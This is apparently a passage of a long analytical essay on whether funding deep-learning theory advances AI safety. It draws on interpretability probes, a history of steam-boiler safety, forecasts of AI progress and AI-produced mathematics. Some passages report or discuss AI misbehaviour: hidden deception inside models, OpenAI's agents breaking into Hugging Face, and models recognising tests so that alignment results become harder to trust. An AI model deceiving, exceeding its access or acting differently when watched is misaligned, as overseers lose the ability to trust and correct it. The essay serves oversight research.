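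Doubts about sparse autoencoders have grown since 2025. Wu and colleagues' comparison of steering methods is subtitled "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Beaglehole and colleagues note that it is hard to pick out a particular concept, such as harmfulness, from the features an autoencoder happens to find. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that this was like fishing for one species with a big net, whereas his group uses the right bait. He was promoting a rival method, but the benchmark by Wu and colleagues supports him when the developer knows which concept to look for.

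A safety engineer often does not know which concept to look for. Someone has to name the concept and collect labelled examples before a recursive feature machine or logistic regression can find its direction. In the cat-and-dog network, an engineer who had never suspected brightness would not have looked for it. A sparse autoencoder might have listed brightness among its features, if someone noticed it in a very long list. This is a good reason to keep studying sparse autoencoders even though they do poorly on benchmarks where the concept is given, because those benchmarks do not test whether a method can find unexpected concepts.

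### Control that testing and fine-tuning do not give

Reading a model's activations is the strongest candidate for a new kind of control. Ordinary tests depend on what the model writes, while a detector that reads activations can find a concept that is missing from the output. The experiments show this in models with up to 70 billion weights. Developers of larger closed models could build the same detectors, but the published results do not show how well they would work on those models.

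The hardest case is still a model that hides its intentions. The detectors learned from labeled examples, such as answers people had marked as true or false, but developers have no such labels for deception that no test has caught. They could get some by deliberately making models deceptive, provided that deception that arises by accident looks the same inside a model. A theory of how training forms the internal features associated with deception could help settle whether it does, but Davarmanesh and colleagues say it remains unclear why concept directions emerge in training at all.

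Steering offers less that is new, because it mostly changes behaviour that prompts and fine-tuning can also change. But it is faster than fine-tuning, and a developer can turn it off at once, which would help in an emergency or when testing what a model can do.

None of these methods has let a developer of a large model predict, before training, which concepts the model will rely on. Deep-learning theory has so far helped more with building AI systems than with controlling them. μP has saved developers money on models with billions of weights, but linear regression and careful experiments could provide most of the control over concepts without the theory. Funding theory for safety therefore means paying mainly for results that do not exist yet.

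## Whether theory came before safety in older technologies

People who support funding deep-learning theory often cite the steam engine, whose theory also came late. Hoogland argues that explosions led Parliament to ask for deeper research, and that engineers needed the resulting science to design safe engines. In JPT's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*, the mathematician Boris Hanin says that engineers built great trains first and then needed theory to build rockets. Yann LeCun uses the steam engine to argue that inventions work before anyone has a theory of them. The records suggest that thermodynamics, the theory both sides have in mind, did little to stop boilers exploding. Experiments on how boilers fail, better materials and enforced tests probably did much more.

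### The Norwich explosion and Carnot's theory

On Good Friday 1817, a boiler explosion on a passenger steamboat leaving Norwich killed eleven people, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. Members already disagreed about the cause when the House of Commons set up a committee in May. Hansard records one blaming cast iron and others blaming an overloaded safety valve, a weighted lid that steam should lift when the pressure gets too high.

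The committee blamed both. Its report, reprinted in Charles Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* (1822), recommended that passenger boats use boilers of wrought iron or copper, that an engineer test each boiler, and that each have two safety valves, one of them out of the engine-man's reach. The valves should open at no more than a third of the test pressure and no more than a sixth of the pressure the boiler was calculated to withstand.

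Hoogland says the committee also made "theoretical requests" for long-term research. The committee's report contains no such requests, and describes the means of prevention as simple and easy. Parliament did not adopt even the practical rules. The bill went through several stages in two days in July, and then the House postponed it for three months, a customary way of rejecting a bill.

The rules did rely on older science. Engineers could measure pressure, and the stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler follows from a short formula:

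stress = pressure × radius / thickness

Calculating the stress in a boiler wall doesn't require a theory of heat. A typical boiler on the Mississippi in later decades was 42 inches across, with a wall a quarter of an inch thick. Steam at 110 pounds per square inch puts that wall under a stress of 110 × 21 / 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. If rust eats away half the thickness, the stress doubles.

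Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, began the theory of thermodynamics in 1824. He complained that people understood little of the theory of steam engines and tried to improve them "almost by chance", which is close to what people now say about neural networks. But he wanted to know how much work an engine could get from heat. *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics* (Norton, 2022) describes his goal as a very general theory of efficiency. He mentioned the danger of steam engines on ships in a footnote, and thought people had greatly exaggerated it.

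In its modern form, his result is

greatest possible efficiency = 1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot)

where the temperatures count from absolute zero. Raising the steam from 40 to 120 pounds per square inch above the pressure of the air raises its temperature from about 141 °C to 177 °C. If the engine releases its waste heat at 40 °C, the limit on efficiency rises from 24% to 30%. The stress on the boiler triples, but the formula has no term for the boiler's walls.

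Thermodynamics therefore gave engineers a reason to use more dangerous pressures, much as a theory of efficient training could help companies build more powerful models. Engineers had already learned from experience that higher pressures saved coal. One witness told the 1817 committee that high-pressure steam had more than doubled the work that engines in Cornish mines did with a bushel of coal.

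### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 a boiler on the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people. Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, how to prevent such accidents. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, Ingham read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was already looking into boilers, and he offered it money. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache drew up a list of experiments costing about $1,500. This safety research was the first private research the federal government had ever paid for.

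Bache's team tested the popular explanations. Many engineers thought that water entering an overheated boiler flashed into steam and burst it. The team injected water into hot steam and found that the more water they added, the further the pressure fell. They also disproved the idea that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. In a quarry outside the city, they burst a boiler by slowly raising the pressure, although steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise could do this.

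They also found a fault in the plugs that French law required on boilers, which were made of a metal alloy that would melt and give warning if the boiler overheated. The steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, making the plug less reliable. To fix this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a tube that let heat through but shielded it from the pressure. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper.

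This was theory in the loose sense that Hobbhahn and Belkin would accept, since it produced general explanations that people could test. It was also slow to reach the people who ran boilers. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) note in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that the Institute's report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and that people were still confused about the causes of explosions a decade later. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a printing of 10,000. Hobbhahn's suggestion of paying people to explain existing theory to safety researchers would address the same problem.

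### The steamboat laws

Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after an explosion on the steamboat Moselle near Cincinnati killed about 150 people. Inspectors had to examine boilers twice a year, but the law did not tell them what to check. The boat owner paid them $5 for each inspection, their only income from the job. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent, and looking at a boiler without putting it under pressure was nearly useless.

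The second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The law also required a locked safety valve, an adequate supply of water, and iron plates stamped with their quality, and it let inspectors license engineers.

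Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled on western river steamboats each year, to distinguish changes in danger from changes in traffic. The table shows averages of their yearly rates.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1825–1830 | 54 | 390 |
| 1831–1838 | 20 | 208 |
| 1839–1852 (after the first law) | 9 | 88 |
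| 1853–1860 (after the second law) | 2 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the first law once they allowed for the downward trend that had begun before it, although the law looks effective in the table. The second law had a large effect. From 1853 to 1860, there were about 63% fewer explosions per person-mile than expected from the earlier trend. The difference shrank from 77% in the first year to 42% in the last because the expected rate was also falling.

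Anonymous mechanics were responsible for much of that trend. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The fire kept burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. In the years before 1852, many owners fitted a separate pump that could run while the boat was stopped. Engineers knew that explosions often followed low water, though they did not know why.

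Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation, but their statistics do not show this. They found no significant drop in explosions starting in 1850, just after the research findings finally circulated widely. The research could have worked gradually, in which case its effect would be hidden in the general trend. The research also influenced the first law, and the Institute had recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties for breaking them.

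A device could have scientific backing and still fail. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) presents Evans' Patent Safety Guard, which the Treasury introduced, as a failure of scientific technology. Inspection also failed to prevent some disasters, including the 1865 explosion of three boilers on the Sultana, in which more than 1,500 people died.

### Factory boilers, insurance and the boiler code

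Factories provide a second test, because the steamboat laws did not cover them. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, counts 209 recorded deaths from British boiler explosions in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better record-keeping explains some of the rise. Deaths then fell to about 41 a year from 1878 to 1885, even though boiler use was growing fast.

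Britain achieved this without compulsory inspection of factory boilers. Manchester manufacturers had founded a private inspection association in 1855, partly to keep the government out, and insurers followed. But in 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of at least 100,000 boilers, and they could not shut down a dangerous one. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided only for inquiries after an accident.

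Bartrip finds the fall hard to explain. The possible causes he lists include stronger joints, machine riveting, the replacement of wrought iron by mild steel from 1865, private inspection, better medical care and a law that made employers liable for injuries. He does not list thermodynamics as a possible cause.

American factories had no federal boiler inspection, and their boilers often exploded. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, cites an insurer's records of 170 explosions in the previous year, which killed 259 people. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives 159 explosions for 1880 and more than 2,000 over the next decade. Physicists had worked out the main laws of thermodynamics by the 1850s, but these boilers were still unsafe a generation later. Meanwhile, owners had raised the usual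 pressure from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

Boiler insurers had a financial reason to look for faults. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written around 1916, Fitch says that inspection took about half of all premiums. Inspectors found almost 179,000 defects in 1915, about 22,000 of them dangerous. Fitch reports that inspection reduced insurers' losses, and that fewer locomotive boilers exploded after federal regulators began to control their design and inspection. He was writing about his own trade, but insurers are unlikely to have spent half their premiums on inspections that did not work.

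Common rules for boilers came last. In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then endorsed a short set of rules. ASME published its first national boiler code in 1914, 90 years after Carnot's book, despite objections from some manufacturers who did not want limits on pressure. Politics and money caused more of the delay than gaps in physics did.

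### What reduced the explosions

The evidence is strongest for enforced pressure tests, because the American figures show a sharp drop when the tests began. Britain's experience suggests that better materials and construction can also cut deaths, with little compulsion. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) describes the progress of those decades as largely empirical, with designers and operators learning from accidents.

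Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that safety devices failed because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler, and that accident rates fell rapidly only once they did, well after 1850. This fits British factories better than American steamboats, where the explosion rate had already fallen by more than 80% before the second law. But Leveson does not credit thermodynamics for the improvement. She says engineers learned about it quickly, while pressure build-up, corrosion and the causes of explosions remained obscure.

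Carnot's general theory of why engines work well came early but did little for safety. Experiments on why boilers burst, which cost $1,500, corrected several dangerous beliefs. For funders of deep-learning theory, the nearest equivalent to the boiler experiments would be research on how training produces deception or shortcuts. A general grant to explain why networks perform so well would be closer to Carnot's work.

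### When a test misleads

Theory can also show that a test is the wrong one. John Taylor, an engineer, told the 1817 committee about a cast-iron boiler he had built. It passed a water test at 100 pounds per square inch and normally ran at about 40, but one day it broke at less than 20. Taylor blamed the fire, which had heated the iron unevenly, so that some parts expanded while others held them back.

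A rough calculation shows why testing the boiler with cold water missed this. In a boiler four feet across with walls an inch thick, 100 pounds of water pressure stresses the metal by about 2,400 pounds per square inch. If one part of the iron gets 100 °C hotter than the rest and cannot expand at all, the stress can reach about 15,000. A cold test doesn't produce this heat stress, so repeating the test wouldn't reveal the problem. An engineer with a theory of how heat stresses metal would have known to test the boiler hot.

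Taylor worked out the cause from the broken boiler, so he did not need a theory in advance. Learning this way is harder when the first failure does great damage. Leveson cites two spacecraft losses, the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight and the Mars Polar Lander, in which every component did what its designers had specified. The components affected one another in ways nobody had planned for, and testing each part against its own specification could not reveal this.

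### Aspirin and intellectual debt

Medicine offers the best case for using things without understanding them. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) uses its title phrase for the gap between knowing that something works and knowing why. By Zittrain's dates, chemists discovered aspirin in 1897 and explained it in 1995. According to its leaflet, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, still has no known mechanism. Zittrain thinks such a debt is often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because no theory explains it.

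Trials can substitute for theory here because every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, so what doctors learn from one group of patients mostly applies to the next. Aspirin can cause bleeding, but doctors could discover this from patients and adjust the dose.

Zittrain worries more about debts that accumulate. People discover many dangerous drug combinations only after the drugs are on sale, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of drugs. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs but about a million combinations of any size. He expects similar interactions among machine-learning systems as they take in one another's output. He also points out that an attacker can search for the rare input that makes a system fail. Students at MIT did this when they altered a photograph of a cat so that Google's software classified it as guacamole.

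He thinks AI predictions about people's health deserve a theory, but that nobody needs one for why an AI system's pizza recipe tastes good. He would keep a record of where society relies on unexplained answers, give academics access to the hidden data and algorithms, and have researchers study the riskiest cases first. His argument supports some funding for theory without assuming that every useful system needs it.

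### How far the comparison with AI goes

Boilers and AI systems are similar in some ways. Engineers improved both by increasing a quantity, steam pressure in boilers and computing power in AI. Commercial pressure also worked against caution in both. British boiler-minders put bricks on safety valves to get more steam, and an AI company may be tempted to cut testing short to release a model sooner.

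Many AI failures so far have also been local enough to learn from. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators could study what the agents had done, and the company could tighten its controls. As long as failures stay local, the methods that worked for boilers are a reasonable model for AI safety.

A boiler's owner might behave differently when an inspector is present, which is why the 1852 law put a safety valve in a locked case, but the boiler itself does not. A language model, however, may recognise that it is being tested, as OpenAI acknowledges in its warnings about GPT-6 Astra. An inspector who suspected a boiler owner of cheating could return unannounced, but a model might recognise an unannounced test too.

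Learning from accidents also requires repeated accidents that society can recover from. About 230 American steamboats exploded in the three decades after 1816, and the rest of the country could compare cases and change its laws. Society could not learn this way from a failure that spread to every copy of a model at once, or that left nobody able to correct it. Leveson argues that, for modern technology in general, engineers have to put more effort into preventing the first accident.

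AI developers also have less time to use what they learn. The design of the western steamboat engine had settled by the end of the 1830s, so a lesson from one boiler stayed useful for decades. Leveson estimated in 2004 that the time from a discovery to a product had shrunk from about 30 years in the early twentieth century to two or three years. AI companies now release new models within months of each other, and a test that suits one model may not suit the next.

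Boiler inspectors also knew what to measure, which is the part of this history that most helps the case for theory. Congress could write 110 pounds per square inch into law because pressure was well understood and had a known connection to bursting. Nobody can yet name a quantity inside a language model that has the same connection to deception, so AI inspectors have no equivalent to measure. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of learning will identify such variables, though experiments might find them first, as they found much else about boilers.

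## Whether a theory could arrive in time, and what a grant would have to achieve

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of learning to solve their ten open directions by about 2036. The theory would help with safety only if its useful parts arrived before AI systems became too capable for people to correct. Nobody knows whether or when that will happen, but ten years is a long time at the present pace of AI.

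### The pace of AI

METR rates AI models by their time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold every year, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, in autumn 2029.

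That extrapolation is probably too simple. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive. It casts less doubt on recent progress, because the best models are now well past 30 minutes, where difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length.

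A bigger problem is that the extrapolation doesn't match data from real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If horizons on real work grew as fast as those on the benchmark, gaps of that size would put real work about a year and a half behind. But Naam reports that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay may be longer.

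Models are also weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training by trial and reward works best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't easily check whether a research direction was well chosen.

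In November 2026 OpenAI published a different measurement, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the probability its models assign to a typical correct token used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%.

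Some of the faster fall in loss may be catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Averaged over the period since 2022, the loss fell by a little under 0.05 a year, which is still about twice the old rate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of overall capability show no matching break in trend. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, but Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

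AI itself seems to be causing part of the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Anthropic had most of the evidence they found most informative removed from the public report, so outsiders can't check the findings well. Forecast timelines were already short before this evidence. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa used a simple model to predict 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032 (METR, *Notes*).

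### What this does to the lag

If capabilities keep advancing at twice their old pace, theorists who need ten years will face systems that would once have taken twenty years to build. That is a serious problem for a theory of particular models, but less so for a theory of training, as long as companies keep training models in the same basic way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many methods AI developers use mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, a theory of pretraining would still apply to much larger models.

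However, such a theory could miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz points out that, in OpenAI's own data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training, particularly reinforcement learning. A theorist who had predicted the loss perfectly would have seen almost no change while the models became far more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

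The need for a theory may also arise before the most powerful systems do. Hobbhahn's argument for theory is strongest once a model can tell a test from real use. A METR study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, published in November 2026, found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looks fake. Results from alignment tests are therefore already becoming harder to trust, about ten years before the theorists' date.

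Companies could instead delay capability gains. Pachocki has proposed that they adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Such limits could give theorists more time and would give companies a commercial reason to pay them. But they are still only a proposal, and companies might meet the milestones without theory, by improving their monitoring.

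### Whether AI will produce the theory

AI might also make the schedule irrelevant by doing the theorists' work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) had already presented results in fields such as geometry, coding theory and circuit complexity. A funder could reasonably ask why it should pay people to work on a theory of neural networks for ten years if AI may soon derive one much faster.

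AI has already helped prove results in learning theory. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026) concerns a simple relative of the methods that train neural networks. The algorithm solves a set of linear equations by repeatedly picking an equation at random and adjusting its guess to satisfy that equation. People reduced the question of its speed to an inequality, and AI proved the inequality with a nearly optimal constant.

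Another result solved an open problem from a 2025 learning-theory conference about how hard it is to compute the most a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) reports that several groups independently found solutions with AI. The prompts used for this paper were rather basic, and the paper notes that someone with a list of open problems no longer needs expertise in the subject to ask for a solution.

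Two papers come closer to the questions about training:

- *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) studies whether a loss that has no bad resting places for gradient descent when data are unlimited can have them when data are finite. The researchers had suspected this since 2021 but could not prove it. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT to test the idea numerically, found the results convincing, and then worked out a proof with it.
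- *Deep lifts* (2026) asks why deep networks generalize. It imagines picking weights at random from all those that fit the training data, so that any success must come from the design of the network and not from gradient descent. The researchers, who used AI to help with the proofs, call this learning rule unrealistic.

None of these papers predicts which concepts a network will learn, partly because the ten open directions are not yet the kind of problem that AI has been solving. An AI model can try to prove an inequality that someone has written down, but nobody can yet state a theorem about when a feature for deception will form, because "feature" has no formal definition.

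AI also still fails at some well-defined problems. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) reports that in June two public models could not prove its main theorem from the problem statement alone. A researcher had already proved it, and AI then helped shorten the proof. But models have improved a lot since June, so this failure is weak evidence of what they can do in December, let alone in 2030.

Simon and colleagues, writing before most of these results, gave three replies to the objection that AI will understand itself before people do.

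1. Theory is already useful and will become more so in the near term.
2. AI is unlikely to solve the theory of deep learning suddenly and on its own. Breakthroughs are more likely to come from human scientists working with AI.
3. Some human oversight of AI will be necessary unless people trust AI to police itself, and a theory that people can follow would give them "a foot in the door".

Deep-learning theory's main success so far is in choosing hyperparameters, so its current usefulness is a weak reason for a safety grant. The prediction that people would work with AI fits 2026 well. In *Relatively Smart II* (2026), people chose the questions and definitions, and GPT-5.6 helped with several proofs, though the researchers had to correct substantive flaws in its suggestions. But if Kwa's forecast is right, this kind of partnership will be largely over by 2032.

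### What people need to understand

The argument from oversight would still hold if AI could do all the research. But it depends on what it means to follow a theory.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, protested against the way AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. Their statement, published by Tao (2026) as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can now solve major problems but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians usually come to understand a new proof over years of giving talks and simplifying it, until a student can learn the idea from a textbook.

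Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and that no one person can fully understand the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. He thinks people can build on computer-checked proofs in the same way.

Nguyen's point also applies to overseers. Suppose an AI system proved that a certain training method never produces a feature for deception, and a proof checker accepted every step. A safety engineer would not have to follow the proof, but would have to know what "a feature for deception" meant in the theorem and whether that covered every way a model might mislead someone. The engineer would also have to know the assumptions. If the theorem held only for infinitely wide networks, or for weights picked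 at random as in *Deep lifts*, it could be true without being a reliable guide to the model in question.

This is already a practical difficulty. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete certificate from a proof checker, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A mismatch wastes some time in pure mathematics, but in a safety case it could lead a company to release a dangerous model. If an AI system wrote both the definitions and the proof, people would also have to consider whether it had chosen definitions that hid a problem.

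Overseers therefore need to understand the definitions and assumptions and know how to test whether they fit a real model, but they can leave most of the derivation to machines. This supports Simon and colleagues' reply, but it is a reason to fund a much smaller body of human knowledge than a full theory of deep learning.

### What becomes scarce when proofs are cheap

OpenAI's model solved about one in eleven of the problems it attempted. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, a solved problem cost very roughly $1,000 to $10,000. The roughly $118,000 it costs to employ a junior researcher for a year would then buy about 11 to 110 results. At these prices, a grant that pays people mainly to prove well-defined theorems looks like poor value.

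But someone has to choose the problems. *Math for AI safety* shows one way to do this. It gathers open problems from several fields, and publishes those that survived an AI audit for anyone to work on. The audit also found a gap in a published proof and suggested a repair. A list like this is cheap to produce, and it becomes more valuable as the cost of solving each problem falls.

Funders would also need to change how they judge success. The mathematician M. Levent Doğan, who replied to the medallists separately from Nguyen, complains that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers. A funder who counts theorems could now get hundreds without learning anything about how networks form concepts.

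Experiments are likely to become scarcer than proofs. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If AI makes a group's labour ten times as productive but its computing power stays the same, research goes about 3.2 (√10) times as fast. If computing power also grows tenfold, research goes ten times as fast. At 3.2 times the speed, the theorists' ten years would shrink to about three.

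Deep-learning theory is a good candidate for help from AI, because small experiments are inexpensive and a researcher can record everything that happens inside the network. But AI companies can use the same AI to build more capable models, and they have far more computing power. Theory would gain on practice only if AI helped theorists more than it helped the companies. That could happen with proofs, since a computer can check them. It seems less likely with vaguer questions, such as how to define a feature, because these require judgement and models' judgement is poor.

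Funders still have reason to pay theorists, at least for the next few years, but mainly to ask questions, design experiments and check that results apply to real models. People usually learn to do these things by proving theorems and getting stuck. The medallists worry that AI will disrupt this training. If a funder stopped supporting students because proofs had become easy to produce, there might later be few people who could ask the questions.

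### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented. They show how the parts of the argument fit together, and should not be read as estimates. Suppose a donor is considering a $10 million grant for deep-learning theory, and writes

benefit = (chance theory is needed) × (rise in the chance of having it in time) × (chance developers use it)

A theory is "needed" if people will lose control of advanced AI without it and keep control with it. Suppose the chance of this is 0.4, the grant raises the chance of having a theory in time by 0.002, and the chance that developers would use it is 0.5. The chance that the grant prevents a disaster is then 0.4 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

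The donor then has to subtract the harm from speeding up capabilities. Suppose bringing dangerous systems forward by a month raises the chance of disaster by 0.002. The grant, which otherwise lowers that chance by 0.0004, breaks even if it brings those systems forward by 0.0004 / 0.002 = 0.2 months, or about six days. If it brings them forward by a day and a half, the harm is 0.0001 and the net benefit is 0.0003.

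People probably disagree most about whether theory is needed. The table varies that number and keeps the harm at 0.0001.

| Chance theory is needed | Benefit | Benefit minus harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.00005 | −0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| 0.8 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |

A fairly sceptical donor, who puts the chance that theory is needed at only 0.2, could still favour this grant. But that chance matters less than the table makes it seem. For a donor who starts at 0.4, becoming certain that theory is needed would multiply the benefit by two and a half at most. The rise in the chance of having a theory in time is much more uncertain, and could easily be ten times smaller. If it were 0.0002, even a donor who was certain that theory was needed would only break even.

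A positive answer also isn't enough to justify the grant. If spending $10 million on better monitoring had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the same disaster, the donor should fund that instead.

### Additionality

The middle number in the calculation has to be the amount the grant itself adds to the chance of having a theory in time. Suppose a project would raise that chance by 0.01 if nobody else did the work, but there is an 80% chance that someone else would do it in time. The grant then adds only 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. If AI made proofs so easy to produce that the 80% rose to 95%, the grant would add 0.0005, and the benefit would fall to 0.0001, the same as the harm.

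The donor should discount the harm in the same way, so a project that duplicates the companies' research on hyperparameters may do little good and little harm.

Additionality is hard to measure because nobody sees what would have happened without the grant. It is easier to judge when NSF managers withdraw awards they had recommended, because a donor can then fund a project that passed expert review but lost its expected funding. The researchers may still find support elsewhere, but the donor can ask what they will do if it declines. A donor who adds money to a popular programme may just let another funder spend less on it.

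### Short and long timelines

The three factors also depend on how soon dangerous AI arrives, so multiplying averages can mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that short and long timelines are equally likely:

| | Short | Long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in the chance of having a theory in time | 0.0002 | 0.0038 |
| Chance developers use it | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The averages are still 0.002 and 0.5. But if the chance that theory is needed is 0.4 in both cases, the overall benefit is now about 0.0006, and 99% of it comes from long timelines. A donor who thinks short and long timelines are equally likely should therefore judge this grant almost entirely by how well it would do if AI progress slowed down or companies agreed to wait. That donor would also want other grants that produce results sooner.

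The case for funding students, textbooks and the hardest open research directions is stronger if timelines are long. A five-year doctorate that starts in autumn 2027 ends in 2032, the year when AI does nearly all AI research in Kwa's model. If progress is slower, the new theorist could have a whole career to do useful work and train others.

Short timelines favour projects that produce something a developer can use within a year or two. One such project would measure how much grading pressure it takes to make a model's written reasoning misleading. Another would compare faults that researchers plant in a model with faults that arise by accident. These projects need access to fairly large models more than they need new mathematics, and even partial answers would help.

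For either kind of grant, a donor could ask for predictions instead of papers. Before a model is fine-tuned on new data, the theorists would predict how its behaviour will change on other subjects. The donor would compare their forecasts with those of experienced engineers and with a simple extrapolation from smaller models. Experts did badly at predicting emergent misalignment in 2025, so a theory that did clearly better would be useful to a developer, even if it covered only fine-tuning. If several well-funded groups tried this for two or three years and never beat the engineers, the donor would have good reason to lower the 0.002 and spend the money elsewhere.
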